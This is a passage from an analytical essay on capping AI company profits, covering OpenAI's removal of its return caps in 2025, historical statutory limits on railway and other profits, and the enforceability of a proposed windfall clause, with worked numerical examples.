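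Weiss's other objection is that a cap can turn owners against safety measures. In his example, Romeo and Juliette each own half of a startup worth $100 million, and each can veto safety decisions. Romeo's stake is capped at $50 million, its current value, while Juliette's has no cap. The managers propose a safety feature that has an equal chance of raising the company's value to $120 million or lowering it to $90 million, for an average of $105 million. Juliette would gain $2.5 million on average, so she votes for it. Romeo would gain nothing if the feature succeeds and lose $5 million if it fails, an average loss of $2.5 million, so he votes against it unless he cares enough about the public benefit.

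In this example, Romeo loses on average only if his cap is between $45 million and $55 million. Below $45 million he receives the same amount whatever happens, and Weiss accepts that even a slight concern for other people would then win him over. Above $55 million he gains, as Juliette does. So a cap causes trouble when an owner is close to it. But each investor in a growing company will eventually get close to a cap, and if their caps differ, someone may always be close to one.

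Many safety measures also work like insurance rather than a bet, so capped owners should welcome them. Suppose the same startup has a 5% chance of an accident that destroys all its value, and a safety feature costing $6 million would remove this risk. The company is worth $95 million on average without the feature and $94 million with it, so Juliette, whose returns are uncapped, votes against it. If Romeo's returns are capped at $40 million, his average payout is $38 million without the feature and $40 million with it, so he votes for it. A cap therefore makes owners more cautious, but whether this helps safety depends on whether the safety measure increases or reduces financial risk.

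Romeo's veto also matters. OpenAI's capped investors had no formal veto over safety decisions, because the nonprofit's board controlled the company. They could still refuse to invest more, and Weiss argues in the same article that such pressure can be as effective as a vote.

A fixed cap also makes investors impatient. To an investor who discounts the future at 10% a year, a payout of 100 times the investment is worth 38.6 times the investment today if it arrives in ten years and 14.9 times if it arrives in twenty. Once the investor expects to reach the cap, a delay for more testing can only reduce the value of the claim. The reported 20% yearly rise would have solved this problem, because the same investor would gain by waiting, as long as the company could eventually pay. A smaller rise, close to the return investors could earn elsewhere, would make them roughly indifferent to delay and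 weaken the cap much less.

### How OpenAI removed the caps

By late 2024 the structure had become an obstacle to raising money. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion on the condition that it change its structure and remove the cap within two years, according to a Reuters report that Weiss quotes. In December the company publicly confirmed for the first time that it planned to restructure (Fortune, 2024). It proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would hold shares but give up full control.

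In April 2025 AI researchers, lawyers and others, including three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to block the plan. Their open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, objected to the loss of nonprofit control and the removal of the caps. The signatories said the changes would "eliminate most, if not all, of the governance safeguards" that OpenAI itself had insisted on. They also said a higher price would not remedy this, because no sum could make up for the nonprofit's loss of control over a company that might build AGI.

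OpenAI revised the plan in May to keep the nonprofit in control, but still planned to remove the caps. Altman wrote that the capped structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but no longer did now that there were many AGI companies. He presumably meant that competition would hold profits down, so the nonprofit would give up less by removing the caps than people had once imagined.

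Critics answered that investors would not bother to remove a cap they never expected to reach. Weiss similarly notes that investor pressure, if accurately reported, counts against the old complaint that OpenAI's caps were too high to matter. But a cap can be expensive even for an investor who thinks extreme success very unlikely. Suppose an investment has a 90% chance of returning nothing, a 9% chance of returning 20 times and a 1% chance of returning 1,000 times. The average return is 11.8 times without a cap and 2.8 times with a cap of 100. The cap removes about three-quarters of the average return, even though it applies in only 1% of cases.

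So Altman could be right that extreme profits had become unlikely, and investors could still have wanted the cap removed. But his argument does not show that the nonprofit should have accepted little in return. If the company's prospects stay the same, every dollar that investors gain from the removal of a cap is a dollar that the nonprofit loses, so the real dispute was over how much the nonprofit should be paid for giving it up.

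OpenAI also risked losing a $20 billion investment from the Japanese company SoftBank if it missed a deadline at the end of 2025, according to Sherwood News. In September OpenAI announced that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion and that the recapitalization, the exchange of the old claims for new ones, would let the company raise the capital it needed. OpenAI completed the recapitalization on 28 October, after the two attorneys general agreed not to object.

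### The terms of October 2025

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives these figures and says that all owners now hold the same kind of ordinary stock and share proportionally in any growth, which rules out capping returns for only some of them.

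The exchange favored Microsoft, which traded a capped claim for an uncapped stake already worth more than the cap. The new stake was worth about $135 billion, according to Fortune (2025), while the cap set as its 2023 target was $92 billion, or $110 billion after one 20% increase. The comparison is rough because a claim whose cap rises by 20% a year can be worth more than its current cap, and because Microsoft also gave up its exclusive cloud rights in the same negotiations.

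The Foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to buy shares in the future at a price set today. It becomes valuable if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires average growth of about 16.6% a year. The further the price is above that threshold at that point, the more shares the Foundation receives.

OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, so outsiders cannot work out what it would pay. Suppose it lets the Foundation buy a tenth as many shares as existed in October 2025, at ten times their price on that date. The company was then worth $500 billion, so if it issues no new shares, the warrant would start to pay above a valuation of $5 trillion. At $10 trillion, it would bring the Foundation $500 billion on top of a 26% stake worth $2.6 trillion. If the company passed $5 trillion in 2035 but fell to $4 trillion by 2040,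 the warrant would pay nothing. The Information reported a source's estimate that the Foundation could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars at a valuation of $5 trillion. That would require more generous terms than these, perhaps a purchase price well below the tenfold milestone.

The Foundation valued its equity at $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes. Those rights are presumably the warrant, which would mean it added about a fifth to the value of the Foundation's stake.

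### What the nonprofit gave up

The two deals can be compared with one equation. Let *C* be the total of all capped claims and *V* the company's value when everyone collects. If all capped claims come first, the nonprofit receives *V − C* under the old deal, or nothing if *V* is smaller than *C*. Under the new deal it receives 0.26*V*, leaving the warrant aside. The two are equal when

*V − C = 0.26V*, so *V = C/0.74*.

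The nonprofit does better under the new deal than the old one as long as the company ends up worth less than about 1.35 times the capped claims.

The value of *C* is hard to establish. The 2023 agreement's target of $275 billion for all investors is a starting point, but every new investment under a cap adds to it. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion. With a cap of six times the investment, that money would have added $732 billion of claims and brought the total to about $1 trillion. The table uses both $275 billion and $1 trillion.

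| Final value of the company | Old deal, *C* = $275 billion | Old deal, *C* = $1 trillion | New deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $25 billion | Nothing | $78 billion |
| $500 billion | $225 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | $975 billion | $250 billion | $325 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.73 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The two deals are worth the same to the Foundation at $372 billion if *C* is $275 billion, and at $1.35 trillion if *C* is $1 trillion. New investment reduces the Foundation's share under the new deal too. If the $852 billion valuation included the money raised in March and the Foundation bought none of the new shares, its 26% stake would have fallen to about 22%.

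The yearly rise in the caps could change the comparison more than anything else. If all $275 billion of capped claims grew by 20% a year and OpenAI paid nothing out, they would reach $4.24 trillion after 15 increases. The old deal would then be better for the nonprofit only if the company were worth more than $5.7 trillion. People who say that the nonprofit gave up nearly everything above the caps usually assume fixed caps.

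The equation also compares final outcomes, not the value of the claims on the day of the exchange. If a company's valuation of $500 billion reflects an even chance of ending up worth $1 trillion or nothing, and capped claims total $500 billion, the nonprofit's residual is worth $500 billion in the good case and nothing in the bad one. Its average value is therefore $250 billion, or half the company. If the company were certain to be worth exactly $500 billion, the residual would be worth nothing. Reasonable people could therefore disagree widely about a fair price. Before the deal closed, Mowshowitz argued that the nonprofit should end up with more than 50% of the shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. His figure depends on a fairly large chance of extreme success, though OpenAI had spent years telling people that such success was possible.

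OpenAI's case rests partly on timing. Taylor (2025), who chairs the board, writes in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit gained "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the old deal it might have waited decades for money, or never received any. Taylor also announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health research and to protecting society against AI's risks. The spending has started slowly. The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025 and approved about $1 billion in grants in the eight months before December 2026, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

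The company also argues that it could not have raised enough capital with the caps in place, so *V* would have been smaller. The economist Luigi Zingales disagreed, saying that a cap of 100 times does not really limit a company's ability to raise funds. He was probably right about the first round, but later investors had much lower caps, and some of them made their funding conditional on having the caps removed. Even so, with capped claims of $275 billion, a company that would have been worth $500 billion under the caps has to reach $865 billion without them before the nonprofit is better off. A company that would have been worth $5 trillion has to reach $18 trillion. It is believable that uncapped fundraising made OpenAI 73% more valuable, but much harder to believe that it would make an already dominant company more than three times as valuable.

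If OpenAI succeeds moderately, the new terms may well be at least as good for the nonprofit as the old ones. If it succeeds on the scale that exit plans are meant for, the nonprofit has exchanged most of the company's value for about a quarter of it and a warrant of undisclosed size. Even after the deal closed, the organizers of *Not For Private Gain* complained that OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its caps. A company that adopts caps could avoid this dispute by publishing the total of its capped claims each year and the rate at which they rise. Outsiders could then work out the residual's value before anyone agreed to sell it.

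## Earlier limits on profit in railways, power, central banking and war work

Governments limited private profit by statute long before OpenAI did, and owners challenged the limits in court. The closest precedents for an exit plan are two railway laws, one British and one American, that let the state intervene when a company's profits passed a stated rate.

### Britain's option on its railways

In the 1840s a British company needed its own Act of Parliament to build a railway. The *Railway Regulation Act 1844*, as published in the Irish Statute Book, gave the Treasury two powers over any passenger line that Parliament authorized from that session onward. The Treasury could use them only from 21 years after the January following the line's own Act, which meant January 1866 at the earliest.

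One power let the Treasury lower a line's fares if its profits had averaged at least 10% of its paid-up share capital over three years. The Treasury could set new charges that it expected to bring profits down to 10%, but it had to guarantee the company that 10% and make up any shortfall. It could not revise the charges again or withdraw the guarantee for 21 years unless the company agreed.

The other power was to buy the line for 25 times its average annual profit. In the final Act the Treasury could do this whatever the line earned, though a company earning less than 10% could ask arbitrators for a higher price. An outline on The Peel Web, a history site, instead describes both powers as depending on profits reaching a set percentage.

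Suppose a line had £1 million of paid-up capital and earned £120,000 a year. The Treasury could cut fares until the line earned about £100,000, or it could buy the line for £3 million. Shareholders would then receive three times their capital, on top of 21 years of dividends. Because the price rose with profits, the purchase option did not cap their returns. By the same formula, an AI company earning $1.2 trillion a year, the example profit threshold used earlier, would cost $30 trillion, or a quarter of gross world product.

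The power over fares was closer to a cap, but the guarantee made it one-sided. If the line's profits fell to £80,000 after the revision, the Treasury had to pay the company £20,000. If traffic grew and profits rose to £150,000, the company kept all of it until the 21 years ended.

A company could also have avoided the 10% trigger by issuing more shares, or by moving expensive repairs into the three years that counted. The Act made companies keep full accounts for those years, send the Treasury half-yearly summaries and open their books to its inspectors. Inspectors could find false entries, but could do little about a company that really had spent the money.

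The most serious weakness was that the Treasury could not act alone. Parliament wanted to leave the policy open, so the Act barred the Treasury from giving notice to any company until a further Act had provided the money and settled the procedure. Nobody could introduce that bill until the companies affected had received three months' warning. Parliament would therefore have had to decide when the companies were rich and had most to lose. No government ever used either power, and when Parliament nationalized the railways in 1947, it based compensation on stock-market prices, not on the 1844 formula.

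### America's recapture clause

The American law took effect at once. Congress wanted competing railways to charge the same rates, because otherwise customers would crowd onto the cheapest line. But rates high enough to keep a weak railway running gave a strong one a large profit. The Transportation Act of 1920 told the federal regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, to set rates that would give each region's railways, as a group, a fair return. For the first two years Congress fixed that return at 5.5% of the value of their property, plus up to 0.5% for improvements. The "recapture" clause applied to any railway that earned more than 6%.

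As the U.S. Supreme Court described the clause in *Dayton-Goose Creek Railway Company v. United States* (1924), a railway paid half of the excess into a federal fund, which the Commission used to lend to railways and buy equipment for them. The other half went into the railway's own reserve, which it could use only for interest, rent and dividends in years when it earned less than 6%. Once the reserve equaled 5% of the property's value, the railway could spend its half of any further excess as it liked.

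For example, a railway with property worth $100 million that earned $10 million a year was $4 million over the limit. Each year it paid $2 million to the Commission and put $2 million in its reserve. The reserve was full in the third year, and from then on the owners could keep a return of about 8%. Recapture was therefore a 50% levy on profits above the limit rather than a ceiling like OpenAI's caps.

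Dayton-Goose Creek, a small Texas railway, earned $21,666 above the limit in ten months of 1920 and $33,767 in 1921. When the Commission asked for half of the excess, the railway sued, arguing that the government was taking its property without compensation. Nineteen other railways filed briefs supporting it.

Chief Justice William Howard Taft answered that the excess had never belonged to the railway. The statute made the railway a trustee of the excess for the United States, and the railway had accepted the money on those terms. He added that people who invest in a business dedicated to public service cannot expect "high or speculative dividends".

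Taft's reasoning is useful to anyone drafting an exit plan. If the plan assigns excess profit to someone else before there is any, a company that later keeps it is taking another party's property, which is more serious than changing a policy. But the trust protects the money only as long as the beneficiary wants to keep its claim. The United States was the beneficiary of the recapture clause, so Congress could give up the claim, just as OpenAI's nonprofit later exchanged its claim for stock.

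### What was a railway worth?

The 6% was calculated on the value of a railway's property, so a higher valuation meant a smaller payment. The railway in the example above, with earnings of $10 million, owed the Commission $2 million if its property was valued at $100 million. At $140 million it owed $800,000, and at $167 million it owed nothing.

The railways wanted the Commission to consider the cost of rebuilding their lines at current prices, which were well above prewar levels. Dayton-Goose Creek complained that the Commission had treated the original cost as the value, but the Court would not examine the figure because the railway had not first asked the Commission to correct it.

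A coal-carrying railway in Illinois, the St. Louis & O'Fallon, had more success. In February 1927 the Commission ordered it to give up its excess income for 1920 to 1923, half to its reserve and half to the government. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the order in *St. Louis & O'Fallon Ry. Co* (1929) because the Commission had ignored the cost of rebuilding the railway, but the justices did not say how much weight that cost deserved. Nine years after Congress passed the law, the Commission still had no settled way to calculate what a railway owed.

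The O'Fallon and a switching railway in St. Louis also claimed to be a single system, presumably to average one company's high profits with the other's low ones. The Court accepted the Commission's finding that they had not proved it. Counting the whole group stops an AI company from hiding profits in a sister company, but it also allows this kind of averaging. A plan that uses a rate of return may therefore need to test each company separately as well as the group.

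The Court also ruled that a railway contesting a recapture order in good faith owed no interest for the time before the trial court's final order, which made delay profitable. If a railway owed $1 million for 1920 and paid it seven years later without interest, it could have earned about $500,000 by investing the money at 6%. An exit plan can remove this advantage by charging interest from the date the debt arose, or by making the company pay the disputed sum into an account that neither side controls.

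AI companies would be even harder to value than railways, because much of their worth lies in models, research and staff. A return cap based on how much money each investor put in avoids this problem, unless an investor contributed something other than cash.

### Who pays for waste?

A limit on profit also weakens the owners' reason to control costs. A railway kept every dollar it saved while its return was below 6%, but only 50 cents of each dollar above that, and it could not spend even those 50 cents freely until its reserve was full. A manager whose railway earned more than 6% could build a grander station and in effect charge half of it to the federal fund.

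Taft expected the reserve to help strong railways avoid "wasteful expenditures and unwise dividends". But the reserve could restrain them only after the money had become profit, and a railway could spend the money before then. This gave railways a clear incentive to spend early, but its size is unknown because neither court case measured how often they did so.

The incentive could have been even weaker under the British guarantee. A company whose profits had fallen below 10% after a fare revision would have gained nothing by saving a pound, because the Treasury would have paid it a pound less.

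An AI company whose investors have all reached a fixed cap would be in a similar position. Its managers might spend the surplus on computers to train a larger model, and the investors would have no financial reason to object. That spending would work against a plan meant to discourage racing. Whoever is entitled to the money above the cap needs the power to question spending, or they may receive little of it.

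### Why Congress repealed recapture

Time reported that the Commission had condemned the clause after a decade's experience and considered it unenforceable, but was still trying to enforce it. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce held 16 days of hearings on railway bills, including repeal of the clause, published as *Railroad Legislation* (1932).

By then the Depression had ruined many railways. Net operating income at the large companies fell from $1.25 billion in 1929 to $326 million in 1932, according to the Interstate Commerce Commission (1933). Around mid-1933, about a sixth of the country's railway mileage was in receivership or reorganization. Trucks had also taken traffic that the railways might not recover.

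Few railways could have been earning more than 6% in those conditions, so repeal probably cost the government little in new payments. The unpaid claims from the 1920s mattered more, because the Commission was seeking a share of profits from good years at a time when many companies could not cover their fixed charges.

In June 1933 the U.S. Congress repealed the clause, ended every pending claim and ordered the Treasury to divide the fund among the railways that had paid into it. Companies that had resisted the law had kept their money all along, so contesting every payment turned out to be the best strategy.

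The regulator itself thought the clause had failed, and the industry was in real distress, so the owners' lobbying does not fully explain the limit's defeat. Even so, long disputes had left large claims unsettled when the bad years came. An exit plan would be safer if it settled each year's payment promptly. It could also let a company in trouble postpone payments without canceling them, so that rescuing the company would not require abolishing the plan.

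### Limits on power companies, banks and a weapons contractor

Some limits worked without anyone having to decide whether profits were excessive. Norway's industrial concession law of 1917 let private companies develop waterfalls under licenses that typically lasted 60 years. When a license ended, the state took over the waterfall and the power station without payment. The long term gave owners time to recover their investment, and the fixed end date left little room for dispute. But publicly owned companies could hold licenses without a time limit, so a private owner could sell to one of them before the license ended and avoid handing over the property for nothing.

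In 2007 the court of the European Free Trade Association ruled that this difference in treatment broke Norway's trade obligations. Norway responded by reserving new licenses for companies that were at least two-thirds publicly owned. A date can thus be a reliable trigger for a plan whose other terms are still open to legal challenge.

The Federal Reserve Act of 1913 limited the banks that own the regional Federal Reserve Banks to a dividend of 6% a year on the capital they had paid in. They cannot sell their stock, so they don't gain when a Reserve Bank's earnings grow. Earnings left after dividends and additions to reserves went to the government as a tax.

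Congress abolished that tax in 1933, the same year it repealed railway recapture. In 1947 the Federal Reserve began paying most of its surplus to the Treasury again, this time by its own decision. The dividend limit has lasted more than a century, probably because nationally chartered banks have to own the stock and no bank buys it hoping for large profits. Congress tightened the limit for large banks in 2015.

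A British community interest company, a legal form that Parliament created in 2004, comes closer to a voluntary exit plan because its founders choose the form. The law then limits total dividends to 35% of the profits available for distribution. An "asset lock" stops the company from giving its assets to its owners. If it closes, whatever remains after it pays its debts and returns members' paid-up capital goes to a charity or another asset-locked organization. The members cannot simply vote to turn it back into an ordinary company. A second rule limited the dividend on each share until 2014, when the government dropped it to make investment easier. The dividend cap does not limit salaries, so owners who work for the company can take money out that way, subject to the regulator's supervision.

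The chemical company DuPont went further during the Second World War, when it built and ran the Hanford plutonium works in Washington State for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The government owned the plant and the plutonium. DuPont had faced accusations of profiteering from munitions in the First World War and did not want to face them again. It left Hanford in 1946 and continued to earn ordinary profits from its other businesses.

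| Arrangement | Trigger | Who received the surplus or asset | Was the trigger reached? | How owners avoided it | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1844 | 21 years, plus a 10% return for fare cuts | Passengers through lower fares, or the state by purchase | The 21 years passed, but no government acted | They had no need to, because Parliament never passed the further Act | Unused when Parliament nationalized the railways in 1947 |
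| US railway recapture, 1920 | Income above 6% of property value | Half to a federal fund, half to the railway's reserve | Yes, from 1920 | Disputes over valuation and delay in court | No, repealed in 1933 |
| Federal Reserve Banks, 1913 | Earnings above the 6% dividend and reserves | US Treasury | Yes | Little opportunity, because banks cannot sell the stock | The dividend limit did, but payments to the Treasury largely stopped from 1933 to 1947 |
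| Norwegian hydropower, 1917 | End of the license, typically after 60 years | The state | Yes | Sale to a public owner first | Changed after the 2007 ruling |
| UK community interest companies, 2004 | Any dividend, or closure | The company's community purpose, or another locked organization | Applies from the first dividend | Possibly through salaries | Yes, but looser since 2014 |
| DuPont at Hanford | Signing the contract | US government | Yes, from the start | No need, because DuPont chose the terms | Until DuPont left in 1946 |

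### Limits set by law and limits a company sets itself

Britain's 1844 Act exempted every railway that Parliament had already authorized, so investors in new lines knew the terms before they put money in. The American recapture clause also applied to existing railways, and some of them fought it in court for years. A limit is probably easier to defend if investors know about it in advance, but these two cases don't prove it, because no British company ever had to give anything up.

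OpenAI's investors also knew their caps in advance, but OpenAI could renegotiate those caps with the people who wanted them removed. A railway could not cancel the 1844 Act by negotiating with its shareholders. A statute also covers a company's rivals, so a railway that had to accept lower fares would not have lost investors to a new line exempt from the rule.

Statutes can also change. Congress changed the American one in the owners' favor, but it had to hold hearings and vote in public. A private company can agree to new terms with its investors before outsiders know the old ones, unless someone with legal authority, such as a state attorney general, can intervene.

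Community interest companies combine the two approaches. The founders choose the form voluntarily, and the law then prevents the members from reversing that choice. Few AI developers would accept a 35% limit on dividends while raising tens of billions of dollars, but a legislature could offer a similar form with a much higher limit. The company would choose its cap before selling shares, and the law would prevent it from removing the cap later.

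### Where AI companies differ

The most obvious difference is risk. A return of 6% or 10% can attract money to a railway that already has customers. If investors think a startup has a 5% chance of success and that they will otherwise lose everything, they need to make 20 times their money when it succeeds to break even on average. The railway percentages are therefore no guide to the right cap for an early-stage AI company, though they are more relevant to a mature developer with steady revenue.

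AI companies also change much faster. The Commission issued its order to the O'Fallon about seven years after the earliest profits it covered, and the British powers began only after 21 years. Anthropic's valuation rose by more than half between May and November 2026. If regulators took several years to value such a company, their figure would be badly out of date.

A state that takes over a railway or a waterfall gets most of what made it valuable, because it cannot leave the country. A government that bought an AI developer would get its computers and models, but the researchers could resign and join a competitor, as OpenAI's employees threatened to do in 2023. Any plan to transfer a developer's business, including current proposals for public ownership, has to give the staff a reason to stay.

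Most of these limits were meant to lower prices or raise public revenue, and none was meant to stop a company from taking risks with other people's lives. DuPont's contract comes closest to the AI case because the technology was so dangerous. DuPont's fee was only one dollar, but the company still built the Hanford plant at wartime speed because the government wanted plutonium as soon as possible.

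## Promising a share of extreme profits

Under recapture, Congress took half of a railway's profit above a fixed rate. The windfall clause proposed by O'Keefe and colleagues would do something similar by contract, without legislation. The company would sign while success is still unlikely, promising a share of any extreme profits to a "distributor", an organization that would pass the money on for the public good.

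### The windfall function

A formula called the windfall function sets how much the company owes each year, based on the whole corporate group's profit before income tax. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate it with four brackets, shown here with dollar amounts for a gross world product of $120 trillion, roughly its current level.

| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | In dollars | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
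|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. A company that earns $600 billion in a year owes nothing on the first $120 billion and 1% of the other $480 billion, or $4.8 billion. A company that earns $2.4 trillion, or 2% of gross world product, owes $10.8 billion on its profit up to $1.2 trillion and $240 billion on the rest. The total is $250.8 billion, about 10.5% of its profit.

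For any profit *P* in the 20% bracket, and a gross world product of *G*, the payment is

*0.01 × 0.009G + 0.2 × (P − 0.01G) = 0.2P − 0.00191G*.

The company keeps at least half of every extra dollar, so it never does better by earning less. A flat rate that took effect at a threshold could penalize it for earning more. If the company owed 10% of its whole profit once that profit reached 1% of gross world product, the dollar that took it to the threshold would cost it $120 billion, so it would keep its profit just below that level.

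The 1% rate raises little money and is about what a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity. O'Keefe and colleagues include it mainly because a company that has made small payments for years will struggle to argue in court that it never meant the promise to be binding, and because the distributor can practice on small sums before the large ones arrive.

In 2018, only Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, earned enough to owe anything. Apple's profit, about 0.06% of gross world product, was too small. Alphabet and Microsoft probably earn enough today to owe a little, but Anthropic is far below the first threshold.

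### Why a company might sign

A windfall clause is voluntary, so a company needs a reason to adopt one. O'Keefe and colleagues think it could help with recruiting, because many AI researchers prefer to work for companies they consider responsible. They cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. That finding concerns reputation in general, and a promise to share profits that may never exist might do much less for a company's reputation.

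Political risk seems a better reason for a company to promise a share. A government that expects payments from a company has less cause to tax it heavily or seize it, and other countries that expect a share would object if the company's home government took everything. But a company will sign for this reason only if it thinks governments will believe the promise, so the argument depends on whether anyone can enforce the promise.

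Directors also need to know that signing is lawful. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose law lets a company give to charity but requires its directors to act in the company's best interests. Delaware courts also expect a gift to be "reasonable", and treat the limit on federal tax deductions for corporate gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a helpful guide. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the court approved a gift to a museum without resolving the parties' dispute over whether it amounted to 7% of the company's net income or at least 15%. O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern American case in which a court struck down a corporate gift.

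A windfall payment could still look unreasonable when it came due. On a profit of $12 trillion, the company would owe $2.17 trillion, or 18%. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the directors by what the promise was worth when they made it, as it would with stock options. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax, which looks absurd in hindsight. But the expected cost of the options was small when Facebook granted them, as investors had valued the whole company at $100 million earlier that year.

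This argument is good for a company that signs early but weaker for the leading developers now. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion has a 10% chance of earning $2.4 trillion a year from 2036 onward. If it succeeded, its windfall payments, discounted at 10% a year, would be worth about $1.06 trillion today. The promise therefore has an expected cost of about $106 billion, or 7% of the company's value.

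Directors might still defend such a promise, particularly in a public benefit corporation or with the shareholders' approval, but they could no longer argue that it costs little. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a company with a better chance of success might promise a smaller share. This would make the clause easier to sign, but the companies most likely to owe something would then owe the smallest share.

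### What a court could do about a breach

If a company earns $2.4 trillion and refuses to pay the share it promised, the sum it owes is known. If the contract is valid, a court can order payment without predicting future profits. Enforcement is harder if the company breaks the promise before it has made the money, perhaps by selling its best technology to a firm that never signed the contract. The rules below are those of English contract law, and other common-law countries have broadly similar ones.

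The usual remedy is damages, meaning enough money to put the injured party where it would have been if the company had kept its promise. But the distributor can recover only losses that both sides could have regarded as "not unlikely" when they signed. If the loss depends on a future event, the judge estimates the chance of that event and awards nothing if the chance is speculative.

Suppose the payments would be worth $1 trillion if the windfall came. If the developer's researchers put the chance of that at 40%, the distributor has lost $400 billion in expected payments. A judge who puts the chance at 2% would award $20 billion, and one who considers the windfall too speculative would award nothing. To persuade the judge, the distributor would need technical records that the developer holds and has a strong incentive to withhold.

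The directors' defense of the clause makes it harder to enforce. They can call the promise cheap because a windfall is unlikely, but the distributor must later argue that both sides knew a windfall was "not unlikely". A small but real chance of an enormous profit might satisfy both tests, though the developer's lawyer would certainly quote the board's original reasoning.

A court can also order a party to do what it promised, a remedy called specific performance. Judges have discretion over it and refuse it in several situations that matter here:

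- Damages would be an adequate remedy. A promise to pay money looks like an obvious example.
- The injured party gave nothing in return for the promise. This would rule out a windfall clause written as a pure gift.
- The order would force the company to break a contract with someone else who had acted in good faith.

The last point leaves a large gap. Suppose the developer sells an exclusive license to its most advanced model for $300 billion and has no other profit that year. Under the illustrative brackets, it owes $1.8 billion. If the buyer then makes a profit of $2.4 trillion a year, the distributor gets nothing more, although a signatory with the same profit would owe $250.8 billion every year. The distributor can try to recover damages from the developer, but it can't claim the technology if the buyer acted in good faith.

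Whether a breach pays depends on a simple comparison. Let *W* be the windfall profits and suppose the company owes 10% of them, close to the average rate at 2% of gross world product. If the company breaks the promise, it has a chance *q* of having to pay damages *D*, and it spends *L* on lawyers. Breach costs less than performance when

*q × D + L < 0.1 × W*.

With windfall profits of $2.4 trillion, keeping the promise costs $240 billion. If the company has a 50% chance of paying $100 billion in damages and spends $2 billion on lawyers, breaking the promise costs $52 billion on average. Contract damages compensate the other party rather than punish the company, so they should not exceed the $240 billion it owed. Even at that maximum, breaking the promise is cheaper unless the distributor has a better than 99% chance of winning.

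The inequality leaves out the costs a company suffers outside court. Staff might resign, customers might leave, and a legislature might tax away more than the company saved by breaching. In the example, these costs would have to reach $188 billion to make breach unprofitable. They might reach that level for a company with trillions in profit, but then staff, customers and legislators would be enforcing the promise, and the contract would mostly serve as evidence that the company had made it.

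### Repairing the contract

The easiest fix is to make the promise part of an exchange. The distributor could pay the company a fee, or fund some of its safety research, in return for a share of any windfall. A court could then at least consider specific performance, which means ordering the company to do what it promised.

A better fix is to promise shares instead of cash. The company could create a special class of shares that pays out only from windfall profits and issue it to the distributor. These shares have no substitute on the market, so a court is less likely to decide that money is an adequate replacement. If the company issues them on the day it signs the agreement, the distributor already owns its claim and needs the court only to protect it.

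The parties can also name a panel of experts in advance to decide how likely a windfall was and how much the distributor has lost. English courts rarely set aside this kind of expert decision. However, the developer will want some skeptics on the panel, and experts chosen in 2026 may know little about the technology of 2040. It would be safer to agree in advance only on how to appoint the panel.

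Both parties could also state in the contract that a windfall is not remote speculation, so that the developer can't argue otherwise later. This could backfire, because English courts refuse to enforce a term that punishes a breach out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest. A judge who doubts that a windfall will ever come could treat a claim for hundreds of billions of dollars as such a punishment.

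None of these fixes recovers technology from an innocent buyer. The contract can forbid the company from selling or licensing its most advanced systems to anyone who hasn't signed a windfall clause, and the distributor can publicize this rule to make it hard for buyers to claim ignorance. But if the company breaks the rule, the distributor may not learn of the sale until after it has gone through.

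### Who receives the money, and how a company could owe less

O'Keefe and colleagues want the distributor to spend well, answer for its decisions, have public legitimacy and keep the companies' support. They admit that these aims can conflict. A company is more likely to sign if it has some influence over the spending, but the clause is partly meant to limit that influence.

Even a simple rule for dividing the money is contentious. The $250.8 billion from the earlier example comes to about $30 for each person alive. An equal split among the 193 UN members would instead give each country $1.3 billion, or about $130,000 per resident in Tuvalu and 90 cents per resident in India. Some people would give more to poorer countries, and others would first compensate workers who had lost their jobs to AI. A legislature would settle such questions for a tax or a public wealth fund. A private distributor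 has no voters, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest electing some of its decision-makers or letting individuals challenge its management in court.

The distributor is also the other party to the contract, so nobody else can enforce the promise unless the contract gives them the right to sue. If the company appoints the distributor's board or pays for its office, the distributor may accept a bad settlement. Before any windfall arrives, the distributor needs independent directors and enough money for a long lawsuit, but the illustrative brackets would pay it nothing until the company's profit passed $120 billion.

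The brackets give shareholders a reason to split the company, even if the contract counts the profits of the whole group and its affiliates. One company with a profit of $2.4 trillion owes $250.8 billion, but two companies that each earn $1.2 trillion owe $10.8 billion each. Shareholders could save about $229 billion a year by dividing the business into two separately listed companies, and they would still own all of it. A term about affiliates may not cover the two companies if no one controls both, so the contract should add together the profits of all successor companies.

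The same arithmetic lets a company owe less by spreading its profit over time. It would owe far less for two years at $1.2 trillion than for one year at $2.4 trillion and one at zero. Basing the payment on average profit over several years would fix this.

No leading AI developer is publicly known to have signed a windfall clause. That includes OpenAI, which helped to fund the 2020 report. The most substantial recent promises to share AI wealth have involved stock.

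### Pledges of shares

A gift of shares has value before the company makes a profit. It also grows with the company, as a windfall payment does, though not at the same rate. Suppose a company pays out all its profit, ignoring tax, and a charity owns 5% of its stock. At a profit of $600 billion the charity receives $30 billion, against $4.8 billion under the illustrative windfall clause. At $2.4 trillion it receives $120 billion, against $250.8 billion. The two are equal when

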